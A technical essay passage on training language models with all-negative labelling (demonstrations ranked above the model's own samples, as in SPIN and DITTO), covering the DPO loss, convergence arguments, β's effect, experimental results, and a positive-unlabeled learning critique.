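# Training a model to rank demonstrations above all its own outputs, and what that does on unseen inputs

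## The training rule and the two kinds of case it does not cover

All-negative labelling trains a language model from demonstrations alone. A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer that a person or a stronger model wrote or chose for it. The developer samples the model's own answers to the same prompts, marks every one as worse than the demonstration without judging its quality, and trains the model on the resulting pairs. Nobody has to compare answers, but the method labels many answers as worse that nobody has read, and it leaves out most of the prompts the model will later receive. Researchers disagree about how this affects the model's behaviour in those two kinds of case.

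### Language models and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it handles in tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a prompt $x$ and whatever part of the answer already exists, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The product of these probabilities along an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens is the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

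Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before the $j$-th. Sampling an answer means drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different answer on each run. For any one prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. These probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of one answer lowers the total probability of the others.

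Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the demonstrations. It minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, a description of NVIDIA's training toolkit, call SFT an important prerequisite for preference training, because a model fresh from pre-training is very unlikely to follow a user's instructions. SFT uses no negatives. Some answers must lose probability as the demonstrations gain it, but nothing in the loss specifies which. With unlimited demonstrations the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the demonstrator's. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, express the same fact by writing SFT as the minimisation of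 a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). The usual way to learn from such pairs is to use the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and $y_w$ beats $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so equal rewards give even odds.

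One can fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for straying from a frozen copy of its starting point. That frozen copy, usually the model as SFT left it, is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a parameter β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The best model under the penalised objective has a known form:

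$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for winner and loser and drops out when one subtracts the two rewards. Substituting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, yields the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

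$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made the answer less likely.

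At the start the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The implicit rewards become +0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each training step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, and pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks the wrong way round. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both answers lose probability, as long as the loser loses proportionally more.

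### How the all-negative rule makes its pairs

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the developer samples two answers to a prompt from the SFT model and a person picks the better one. Both candidates come from the same source, so the label has to reflect something about their content. All-negative labelling drops the comparison:

1. Take a prompt that has a demonstration.
2. Sample an answer to it from the current model.
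3. Record the demonstration as the winner and the sample as the loser.
4. Do this for all the prompts and train on the pairs with a DPO-type loss.
5. Sample again from the newly trained model and repeat.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses this loop in a method called SPIN, which needs only the dataset already used for SFT. SPIN also replaces the reference model with the newly trained one after each round. DITTO, from *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), is designed for a handful of demonstrations and keeps the reference model fixed.

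The label is justified only on average. Shaikh and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's answers earn the highest expected reward of any source, so a model's samples can do no better on average. Training, however, labels every individual sample as worse than the demonstration it is paired with. A model can be worse than the demonstrator on average and still produce many good answers, including some better than the demonstrations they are paired with. Zeng and colleagues call the labelling reasonable on the assumption that the demonstrations are of high quality, but the samples can be of high quality too, and will be more often as the model improves.

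### Undemonstrated answers and unseen prompts

Suppose a user supplies seven emails, each with a line describing its task. Seven is also the number of training texts per author in the benchmarks of Shaikh and colleagues, which draw on emails, blog posts and news articles. One email takes three short sentences to ask a supervisor for comments on a chapter. The developer samples ten drafts for each task, seventy in all. Most are long and stiff. A few are brief, polite and accurate, and the user would have sent them unchanged, but they become negatives along with the rest.

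"Off the demonstrated set" can refer to either an undemonstrated answer or an unseen prompt. An undemonstrated answer is any answer to one of the seven prompts that was not demonstrated, such as a good alternative draft of the note to the supervisor. An unseen prompt is one for which training included neither a demonstration nor a model sample, such as a request for a letter of condolence or a question about tax.

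The rule labels undemonstrated answers, though the labels may be wrong. Only answers that come up in sampling actually get a label, but any other undemonstrated answer would get the same label if it were sampled. Until an answer is sampled, the loss constrains its probability only loosely. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of one half each and the third zero, and the data contain a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second answer has zero probability and the first has more than zero. All the remaining probability can go to the third answer, which is not in the data.

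The labels also do not rank the samples against one another. The good draft and the worst draft of the note to the supervisor both appear as losers to the same email. In an experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learning to separate demonstrations from samples gave only a weak guide to which sample was good. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained discriminators, classifiers that separate demonstrations from model samples, on eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. On held-out data, the discriminator for adult audiences scored a random demonstration above a random sample about 83% of the time, and the one for children about 91%. But when they used these scores to pick the best of sixteen samples for a prompt, the pick beat a randomly chosen sample in only 58% of the comparisons that were not ties. The sixteen samples closely resembled one another,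 which probably explains part of the gap.

The rule supplies no labels for unseen prompts, but training can still change the model's answers to them. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step that shortens the note to the supervisor can also affect other answers. This would not happen if the model kept a separate table of probabilities for each prompt. The effect may be welcome, such as an eighth email in the user's style, or unwelcome, such as a letter of condolence cut to three curt sentences. Mistakes on the seven training prompts can also affect other prompts. If training penalises a good draft with a courteous phrase, that phrase may become rarer in emails of every sort. A reader could find the mislabelled drafts by checking all seventy, but finding the effects on unseen prompts requires testing the model on them.

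Wiliński and colleagues ran such a test with all-negative pairs, as a baseline for their own method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion parameters, on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-5.1. Another language model then compared each trained version with the original on 800 held-out cases, half addressed to adults and half to children. Excluding ties, SFT alone won 79.0% of comparisons. DPO on all-negative pairs after SFT won 82.0%, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The same DPO training without SFT first won 46.9%, statistically no better than the original model. Behaviour on unseen prompts therefore improved, but in this setting SFT accounted for nearly all of the measurable gain. The test covered only one recipe on one small model, and a judge's overall preference would not reveal damage confined to a few kinds of prompt.

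### Where the rule comes from

The idea developed in imitation learning before it was applied to language models. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating proficient agents. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state the agent encounters. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to repeat the expert's action in each recorded state, and SFT is its counterpart for text.

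*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) added the contrast with the agent's own behaviour. In this method, GAIL, the agent acts, and a discriminator learns to separate the resulting state-action pairs from the expert's. The agent then trains to produce behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and the two steps repeat. Each pair is labelled by whether it came from the expert or the agent, and nobody judges whether the action was good. (The original formulas label the expert 0 and the learner 1, but most later code reverses this, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025).) In SPIN, successive versions of one language model fill the two roles, and the implicit reward serves as the discriminator's score.

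Ho and Ermon also saw that matching the demonstrations exactly would be too strict when data is limited. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most pairs of state and action. An agent that matched it exactly would have to avoid all of those pairs "simply due to lack of data", including ones the expert would have been happy to choose. In the email example, the model could write only the seven demonstrated emails. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced exact matching with a penalty that grows smoothly with the mismatch.

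In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) removed the discriminator. Their agent receives a reward of 1 for each step in the expert's recordings and 0 for each step of its own, regardless of what the step achieves. They noticed that as the agent improves, more of its expert-like steps enter the training data with a reward of 0, so the effective reward for imitating the expert decays. At their default setting, drawing half of every training batch from the demonstrations keeps that reward from falling below one half. They found no loss of performance from the decay as long as they stopped training once the error had converged.

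SQIL's method for handling unfamiliar situations transfers poorly to language models. Reinforcement learning also assigns value to states that lead to demonstrated ones, which gives an agent that has drifted off course an incentive to return. A language model can similarly steer back within an answer, where its own earlier words are part of the state, but it cannot return to a familiar prompt because the user chooses the prompt.

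This work has produced three views of the rule. The first is that all-negative training recovers the demonstrator's distribution, because the pressure against good samples disappears once the model's answers are statistically indistinguishable from the demonstrations. The second draws on positive-unlabeled learning, which trains classifiers on known positives and examples whose labels are unknown. It treats the model's samples as examples of the unknown kind, so marking them all as worse is a labelling error that needs correcting. The third is that the main harm comes from lowering the probability of samples at all, good or bad, because that probability can move to answers that nobody has labelled.

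## The first view: the rule recovers the demonstrator's distribution

Supporters of the first view accept that all-negative labelling marks good answers as worse, but they argue that these errors cancel. An answer that the demonstrator would also give is ranked lower when the model produces it and higher when it appears among the demonstrations. If the model gives the answer exactly as often as the demonstrator does, the two effects balance and training doesn't change the answer's probability.

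Chen and colleagues turn this intuition into two theorems about SPIN. The theorems assume unlimited data and exact optimisation. Most of the dispute over the first view is about what happens when those assumptions fail.

### From a two-player game to the loss

SPIN starts from a game between two versions of the same language model. The model after $t$ rounds is $\pi_t$, and the demonstrator's distribution is $\pi_{\text{dem}}$, the probability that the demonstrator would give each possible answer to a prompt.

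The first player picks a scoring function $f$ that gives high scores to demonstrations and low scores to samples from $\pi_t$. The simplest goal would be to maximise the average gap $f(x,y) - f(x,y')$, where $y$ is a demonstration and $y'$ a sample. But that gap has no upper limit, so training could drive the samples' scores towards minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore use a logistic loss, which flattens out once the gap is large:

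$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_f \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

The second player then picks a new model whose answers score well under $f_{t+1}$, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from $\pi_t$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

This is the penalised objective behind DPO, with $f_{t+1}$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model. Its solution is therefore $\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f_{t+1}(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

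Chen and colleagues merge the two moves by allowing only scoring functions that correspond to some language model $\pi_\theta$:

$$f(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

With this choice, the second player's best model is $\pi_\theta$ itself. Finding the best scoring function and finding the next model become one problem, with the loss

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

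This is the DPO loss on all-negative pairs, with the previous model as reference. The derivation doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model or any notion of quality, because $f$ only measures how much an answer looks like a demonstration rather than a sample. Zeng and colleagues repeat the derivation in their 2026 tutorial and describe the aim as recovering "a demonstration-level policy".

### Why mislabelled answers cancel

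Take one prompt and two of its possible answers, A and B. A pair with A as winner and B as loser arises when the demonstrator gives A and the model gives B, which happens with probability $\pi_{\text{dem}}(A)\,\pi_t(B)$. The opposite pair arises with probability $\pi_{\text{dem}}(B)\,\pi_t(A)$. These labels contradict each other. The logistic loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the log of the ratio between the two frequencies:

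$$f(A) - f(B) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dem}}(A)\,\pi_t(B)}{\pi_{\text{dem}}(B)\,\pi_t(A)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dem}}(A)}{\pi_t(A)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dem}}(B)}{\pi_t(B)}$$

The same holds for every pair of answers. So, apart from a constant for each prompt, the best score for an answer is the log of its density ratio (its probability under the demonstrator divided by its probability under the model), which is calculated without any measure of the answer's quality.

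Suppose the demonstrator gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, while the model gives each half the time. Out of 100 pairs of a demonstration and a model sample, about 30 rank A above B and 20 rank B above A. The other 50 have no effect because both answers are the same. B may be a good answer, but it is ranked below A more often than above it. The score gap that best fits these rankings is log(30/20), about 0.41 in A's favour, which is the right direction because the model gives A too rarely. If the model were already at 60/40, each ranking would occur 24 times and the gap would be zero.

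Chen and colleagues prove the general version of the balanced case in Theorem 5.2, assuming that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator's distribution exactly. If $\pi_t$ equals $\pi_{\text{dem}}$, no other setting has a lower loss, whatever the value of β, and training stops. This is because every pair is as likely as its reverse, so any preference that lowers the loss on one raises it at least as much on the other. If $\pi_t$ differs from $\pi_{\text{dem}}$, there is a β for which another setting has a lower loss, and training continues. Their proof covers every β below some threshold. The threshold is unnecessary if the model is flexible enough, because a small enough step towards the demonstrator then lowers the loss at any β.

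Theorem 5.4 gives the result of a single round. If optimisation is exact and the model is flexible enough, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{dem}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula follows from setting the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$, equal to the log density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. At β = 1 the right-hand side is $\pi_{\text{dem}}$, so one exact round produces the demonstrator's distribution.

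All this requires the demonstrations to be a random sample of what the demonstrator would write. Positive-unlabeled learning has a similar assumption, called "selected completely at random" (SCAR). If a user supplies only their seven best emails, the model is trained to match those emails rather than the user's usual writing. That may be what the user wants, but the model's more ordinary drafts then lose more comparisons than they win.

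### The first step of every round is an SFT step

The same balance appears in the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the parameters. For one pair, the gradient of the SPIN loss is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

where Δ is the implicit reward of the demonstration minus that of the sample. At the start of a round $\pi_\theta$ is a copy of $\pi_t$, so both rewards are zero and $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 1/2 for every pair. Averaged over the samples, the second term is then

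$$\frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{y'} \pi_t(y' \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla \sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) = \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The first equality holds because $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_t$ are still identical, so they cancel. The sum of all the probabilities is one whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero. Put less formally, pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no net effect. Only the demonstrations' term is left, and it equals the gradient of the SFT loss multiplied by β/2. On average, then, the first step of each round is an ordinary SFT step. (SPIN's optimiser, RMSProp, rescales gradients by their recent size, so the factor β/2 makes little difference to the length of the step.)

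*On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models* (Goodfellow, 2014) found the same cancellation ten years before SPIN in noise-contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. Crude noise is easy to recognise, and a model trained against it often fits the data badly. As an extreme remedy, Goodfellow considered generating the noise from a fresh copy of the model after every training step. The noise term then vanishes in expectation, leaving half the gradient of maximum likelihood, the objective used in SFT. Goodfellow's loss classifies examples one at a time while SPIN's compares them in pairs, but both results depend on the model's probabilities adding up to one.

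Chen and colleagues compare SPIN with generative adversarial networks, which train a generator against a separate discriminator. Goodfellow proved that no choice of discriminator makes such a generator's expected gradient match that of maximum likelihood. In SPIN, however, the model being trained also defines the scores that separate demonstrations from samples, as in noise-contrastive estimation. This is what makes the link to SFT possible.

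The equivalence holds only on average and only for the first step. A finite batch of samples still adds noise, and *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that the variance of the noise-contrastive gradient can exceed that of maximum likelihood. SPIN's first round took about 1,560 steps (two passes over 50,000 pairs in batches of 64). After the first step, the samples no longer came from the model being trained, and pairs began to receive different weights.

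From the second round on, even the first step of each round differs from SFT, because Chen and colleagues combined each round's new samples with the previous round's. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that the official code therefore draws the losers evenly from the last two models, while the published algorithm uses only the latest. The older half of the samples does not cancel, because the model has moved away from the distribution that produced them. Theorem 5.2 does not cover this version either, because with mixed losers the best score compares the demonstrator with the mixture. A model that matched the demonstrator's distribution would move away from it in the next round unless its predecessor had matched it too.

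### How large β must be

From Theorem 5.4, Chen and colleagues infer that SPIN "naturally converges" to the demonstrator's distribution. Their formula supports this only for some values of β. The calculation that follows is not in their paper, but it needs nothing beyond the formula. For two answers A and B, define the model's error in log-odds as

$$e_t = \log \frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dem}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{dem}}(B)}$$

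Taking logs in Theorem 5.4 and subtracting gives

$$e_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right) e_t$$

The error shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires β to exceed 1/2. At β = 5, each exact round removes a fifth of the error. When β is between 1/2 and 1, the model overshoots the target by less each round, and when β is below 1/2, the overshoot grows.

SPIN used β = 0.1 in its first three rounds, which makes the factor −9. In the earlier example, the demonstrator splits 60/40 between A and B, and the model starts at 50/50. One exact round at β = 0.1 raises the model's odds of A to 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, so it gives A with probability 0.98. A second exact round makes A rarer than one answer in a hundred trillion. Theorem 5.2 still holds, since 60/40 is the only distribution at which training would stop, but exact training never reaches it.

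Chen and colleagues saw part of the problem. They observed that a smaller β produces a larger change per round and that raising β near the end makes training more stable. They raised it to 5.0 for the fourth and last round. The earlier rounds must have ended well short of their exact optimum, or the model would have become useless. This is plausible given the settings, which were two passes over the data at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. When Chen and colleagues extended the first round to more passes, benchmark scores levelled off and did not fall.

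The rule targets the demonstrator's distribution alone only if the reference model is reset to the previous model after every round. Alami and colleagues add a second penalty that keeps the model near the original base model, which is equivalent to using a weighted geometric average of the previous model and the base model as the reference. They report results with 95% of the weight on the previous model. By the same arithmetic as above, exact training would then come to rest at a geometric average of the demonstrator and the base model. With that weighting and β = 0.1, the base model has about 0.5% of the weight. If the developer never updates the reference model, as in DITTO, training on pairs of demonstrations and current samples would come to rest, if at all, at an average that gives the reference model a weight of β/(1+β), or about 9% at β = 0.1.

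Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, trace SPIN's instability to the absence of any limit on its implicit reward. They treat SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation, the family that includes GAIL, and propose a variant called SPIF that subtracts a penalty on squared rewards. If $c$ is the strength of the penalty, the best reward for an answer works out at

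$$r(y) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{dem}}(y) - \pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{dem}}(y) + \pi_t(y)}$$

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. One exact round can therefore change the odds between two answers by only a limited factor. Their convergence analysis concerns the average of the models from all rounds, in an algorithm that also restricts how much the reward can change from one round to the next. A guarantee of this kind is weaker than it sounds, because individual models could swing around the target as long as the swings averaged out. (Another explanation of the instability blames a loss that depends only on the gap between two rewards. It comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, whose SPIN runs declined after iteration 2, and from *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026).)

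### One demonstration per prompt

The count of 30 pairs against 20 depends on the demonstrator answering the same prompt many times, but SPIN's training data had one answer per prompt. If that answer is A, then A wins every pair where the model samples a different answer. B never wins a pair to offset its losses, so the best score gap is infinite. The exact optimum gives zero probability to every answer the model could have sampled except A. Setting $\pi_{\text{dem}}(B) = 0$ in Theorem 5.4 gives the same result at any β, because a KL penalty cannot offset an infinite reward.

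SFT has the same defect as all-negative labelling. With a single demonstration, its loss is lowest when that answer has all the probability. Either method has the problem that Ho and Ermon saw in exact matching if it is taken to its exact optimum. Developers therefore have to avoid the optimum in the theorems.

One point in favor of the first view is that the effects of training partly cancel across prompts, because the network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose a courteous closing phrase appears in three of the user's seven emails and in thirty of the model's seventy drafts. Each email is in ten pairs, so the phrase appears thirty times among the winners and thirty times among the losers. Early training should leave its frequency roughly unchanged. If sixty drafts contained the phrase, training would correctly make it rarer, since the user writes it in fewer than half of their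 emails.

But this works only for features that recur. The exact wording of a good draft to the supervisor doesn't appear among the winners, so nothing stops training from penalizing that draft as a whole. The model probably learns the recurring features before it learns to penalize particular drafts, which is one reason to stop early.

The KL penalty also helps, though less than its name suggests. Its coefficient β determines how soon the SPIN loss stops pushing on a pair. The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ on a pair starts at 0.5. At β = 5, it falls to 0.05 once the demonstration has become about 1.8 times as likely, relative to the sample, as it was at the start of the round. At β = 0.1, the same drop requires a factor of about six trillion, or about 16% per token over a 200-token answer. Even so, at SPIN's usual setting of β = 0.1, the loss does little to limit the training on a pair, and most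 of the restraint has to come from the low learning rate and the short schedule.

A firmer restraint is to cap the density ratio. A plain ratio grows without limit where one distribution gives almost no probability to answers that the other often produces. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, divide the distribution of preferred answers by a mixture of preferred and rejected ones. If preferred answers make up a share $m$ of the mixture, this relative density ratio can never exceed $1/m$. They assume that the reference model is itself such a mixture, and derive a loss that stops raising a preferred answer's probability once it reaches $\pi_{\text{ref}}/m$. With $m$ = 0.5, training can at most double the probability of any preferred answer. A long demonstration usually has a tiny probability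 under the reference model, so doubling it still leaves nearly all the probability on other answers.

Takahashi and colleagues prove that, even with the cap, the model converges to the distribution of preferred answers as the data grow, provided that their mixture assumption holds and the model is flexible enough. They tested the method on two labelled preference datasets, using Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. On one, its length-controlled win rate was 17.3%, against 15.7% for a method that uses the plain ratio. On the other, the rates were nearly equal, at 17.1% and 17.3% respectively.

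These experiments did not pair demonstrations with the model's own samples, and the theory does not directly apply to that setup. Under all-negative labelling, the rejected answers come from the reference model, so the reference model can be a mixture of preferred and rejected answers only if it already agrees with the demonstrator. SPIF allows the model's samples as negatives, but its bounded reward only delays the finite-data problem. An answer missing from the demonstrations gets a reward of −1/c in every exact round, so its probability relative to the demonstrated answer keeps falling towards zero.

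### What happened when Chen and colleagues ran SPIN

The original SPIN experiment, from 2024, used a model that is now small and old. It started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 dialogues. Chen and colleagues took 50,000 prompts from that dataset and ran four rounds, numbered 0 to 3. They measured the results on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten.

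| Model | Peak learning rate | β | Leaderboard average | Gain | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 58.14 | – | 5.94 |
| Iteration 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 60.80 | 2.66 | 6.46 |
| Iteration 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 62.12 | 1.32 | 6.65 |
| Iteration 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 62.97 | 0.85 | 6.78 |
| Iteration 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 | 63.16 | 0.19 | not reported |

More than three quarters of the leaderboard gain came from two of the six tests. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 43.73 to 54.90. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.92 to 59.99. After iteration 1, the average already exceeded the 61.31 scored by a model trained from the same starting point with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4.

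Chen and colleagues interpret the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching a limit, as expected from the theorems. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value before iteration 2 and multiplied β by fifty before iteration 3, and both changes would shrink the later gains no matter how far the model was from that limit.

The first view also does not easily explain why SPIN did better than further SFT. One more epoch of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered the average to 57.23, while SPIN raised it by five points. If both methods aim at the same distribution and begin with the same step, the theorems cannot explain this difference. It must come from the later steps, where the negatives no longer cancel, or from the limits of finite data. The negatives seem to have helped in a way the theorems do not describe.

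Benchmark scores also don't measure how close a model is to its demonstrator. A few outputs printed in the paper show this more directly. One prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The demonstration explains that the assistant has no access to current data and suggests where to look. By iteration 2 the model had learned to begin with the same disclaimer, but it still gave a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, which it attributed to a 2019 report by the accountancy firm PwC.

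Alami and colleagues' experiments show how much the results depended on departures from the published algorithm. They trained gemma-2b, a smaller model, with their extra penalty. When the losers came only from the latest model, as the theorems require, the leaderboard average stayed flat over three rounds, at 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. When the losers came evenly from the last two models, it rose from 46.65 to 47.19 and then 47.60. A difference of about one point on one small model is weak evidence, but it favours the version that the theorems do not cover. Alami and colleagues also got promising results when they drew losers from all earlier models, which further smooths the changes between rounds.

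Chen and colleagues describe their demonstrations as human data, but OpenAI's Turbo models had produced the UltraChat dialogues. The demonstrator was therefore a stronger language model, and a perfect run of SPIN would have copied its distribution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits performance. Using a model as the demonstrator has an advantage for the first view, because a developer can sample it many times on the same prompt to get the repeated answers that the cancellation requires, but Chen and colleagues used one answer per prompt.

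## The second view: model samples are unlabeled, not negative

On the first view, an answer should lose probability if the model gives it more often than the demonstrator does. Supporters of the second view ask instead whether the answer is good, so they consider it an error to label any good sample "worse". Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, raised this objection to adversarial imitation in robotics. As a robot improves, it succeeds more often, but the training method still counts its successes as negatives.

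Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning deals with data in which only some of the positives are labeled. Such data are common in other settings. A medical record, for example, lists the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but the patient may have others that nobody has looked for. In their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) describe the assumption that every unlabeled example is negative as the simplest and most naive one. They explain that it is popular because it lets people use ordinary classification methods. All-negative labeling makes the same assumption about model samples.

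### Right order, wrong scale

Let $p_+$ be the distribution of good answers to a prompt and $p_-$ the distribution of bad ones. The pool of model samples then has the distribution

$$p_u(y) = \alpha\, p_+(y) + (1-\alpha)\, p_-(y)$$

where the class prior α is the share of good answers in the pool.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked on a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. It listed over 4,000 proteins that belonged in it and none that did not. They considered what happens if one trains a classifier to separate listed proteins from unlisted ones, as though the unlisted ones were all negatives. Their main assumption was "selected completely at random" (SCAR), which means that every positive has the same chance $c$ of carrying a label. An example carries a label only if it is positive and someone has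 picked it, so

$$\Pr(\text{labelled} \mid y) = c \cdot \Pr(\text{good} \mid y)$$

The classifier's score is therefore the true probability multiplied by a constant $c$, so it ranks the examples correctly but on the wrong scale. In a test on artificial data, Elkan and Noto labelled a fifth of the positives and estimated $c$ from the classifier's average score on 20 held-out labelled points. Their estimate was 0.193, and the true value was 0.2. Dividing the scores by that estimate gave nearly the same classifier as training on complete labels, at least wherever both classes were common.

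For all-negative labelling, take 100 demonstrations and 100 samples with α = 0.5. The 200 answers include 150 good ones, of which 100 are demonstrations, so an answer that is certainly good scores 100/150, or 0.67. The general formula for equal numbers is

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

and an answer that is certainly bad scores 0. At α = 0.9 the good answers score 0.53, and as α approaches 1 their score approaches 0.5, which is no better than a guess. Bad answers still score 0 at that point, but hardly any are left for the classifier to learn from.

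The scale of the scores matters when they are compared with a threshold. Seven emails and seventy drafts give ten samples per demonstration, so an answer that is certainly good scores 1/(1+10α), or 0.17 at α = 0.5. A filter that kept only answers scoring above 0.5 would discard every answer, including the good ones.

Elkan and Noto's result partly supports the first view. SPIN's ideal score for an answer is the log of its density ratio. Under SCAR, that ratio is 1/α for answers that are certainly good and zero for those that are certainly bad. If good and bad answers do not overlap, one exact round at β = 1 removes the bad answers and multiplies the probability of every good answer by the same factor. The good answers therefore keep their original proportions, even though every good model sample was mislabeled.

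But SCAR is a much stronger assumption for language models than for proteins. The curators of a protein database choose from one population, whereas a demonstrator and a model each write their own answers. So SCAR holds only if the model's good answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations.

### Correcting the loss

PU learning also offers corrections for the mislabelled samples. Let $g(y)$ be a score that should be positive for good answers and negative for bad ones, and let $\ell(z)$ be a loss that falls as $z$ rises. If the true labels were available, training would minimise the expected loss, or risk:

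$$R(g) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(g(y))] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(-g(y))]$$

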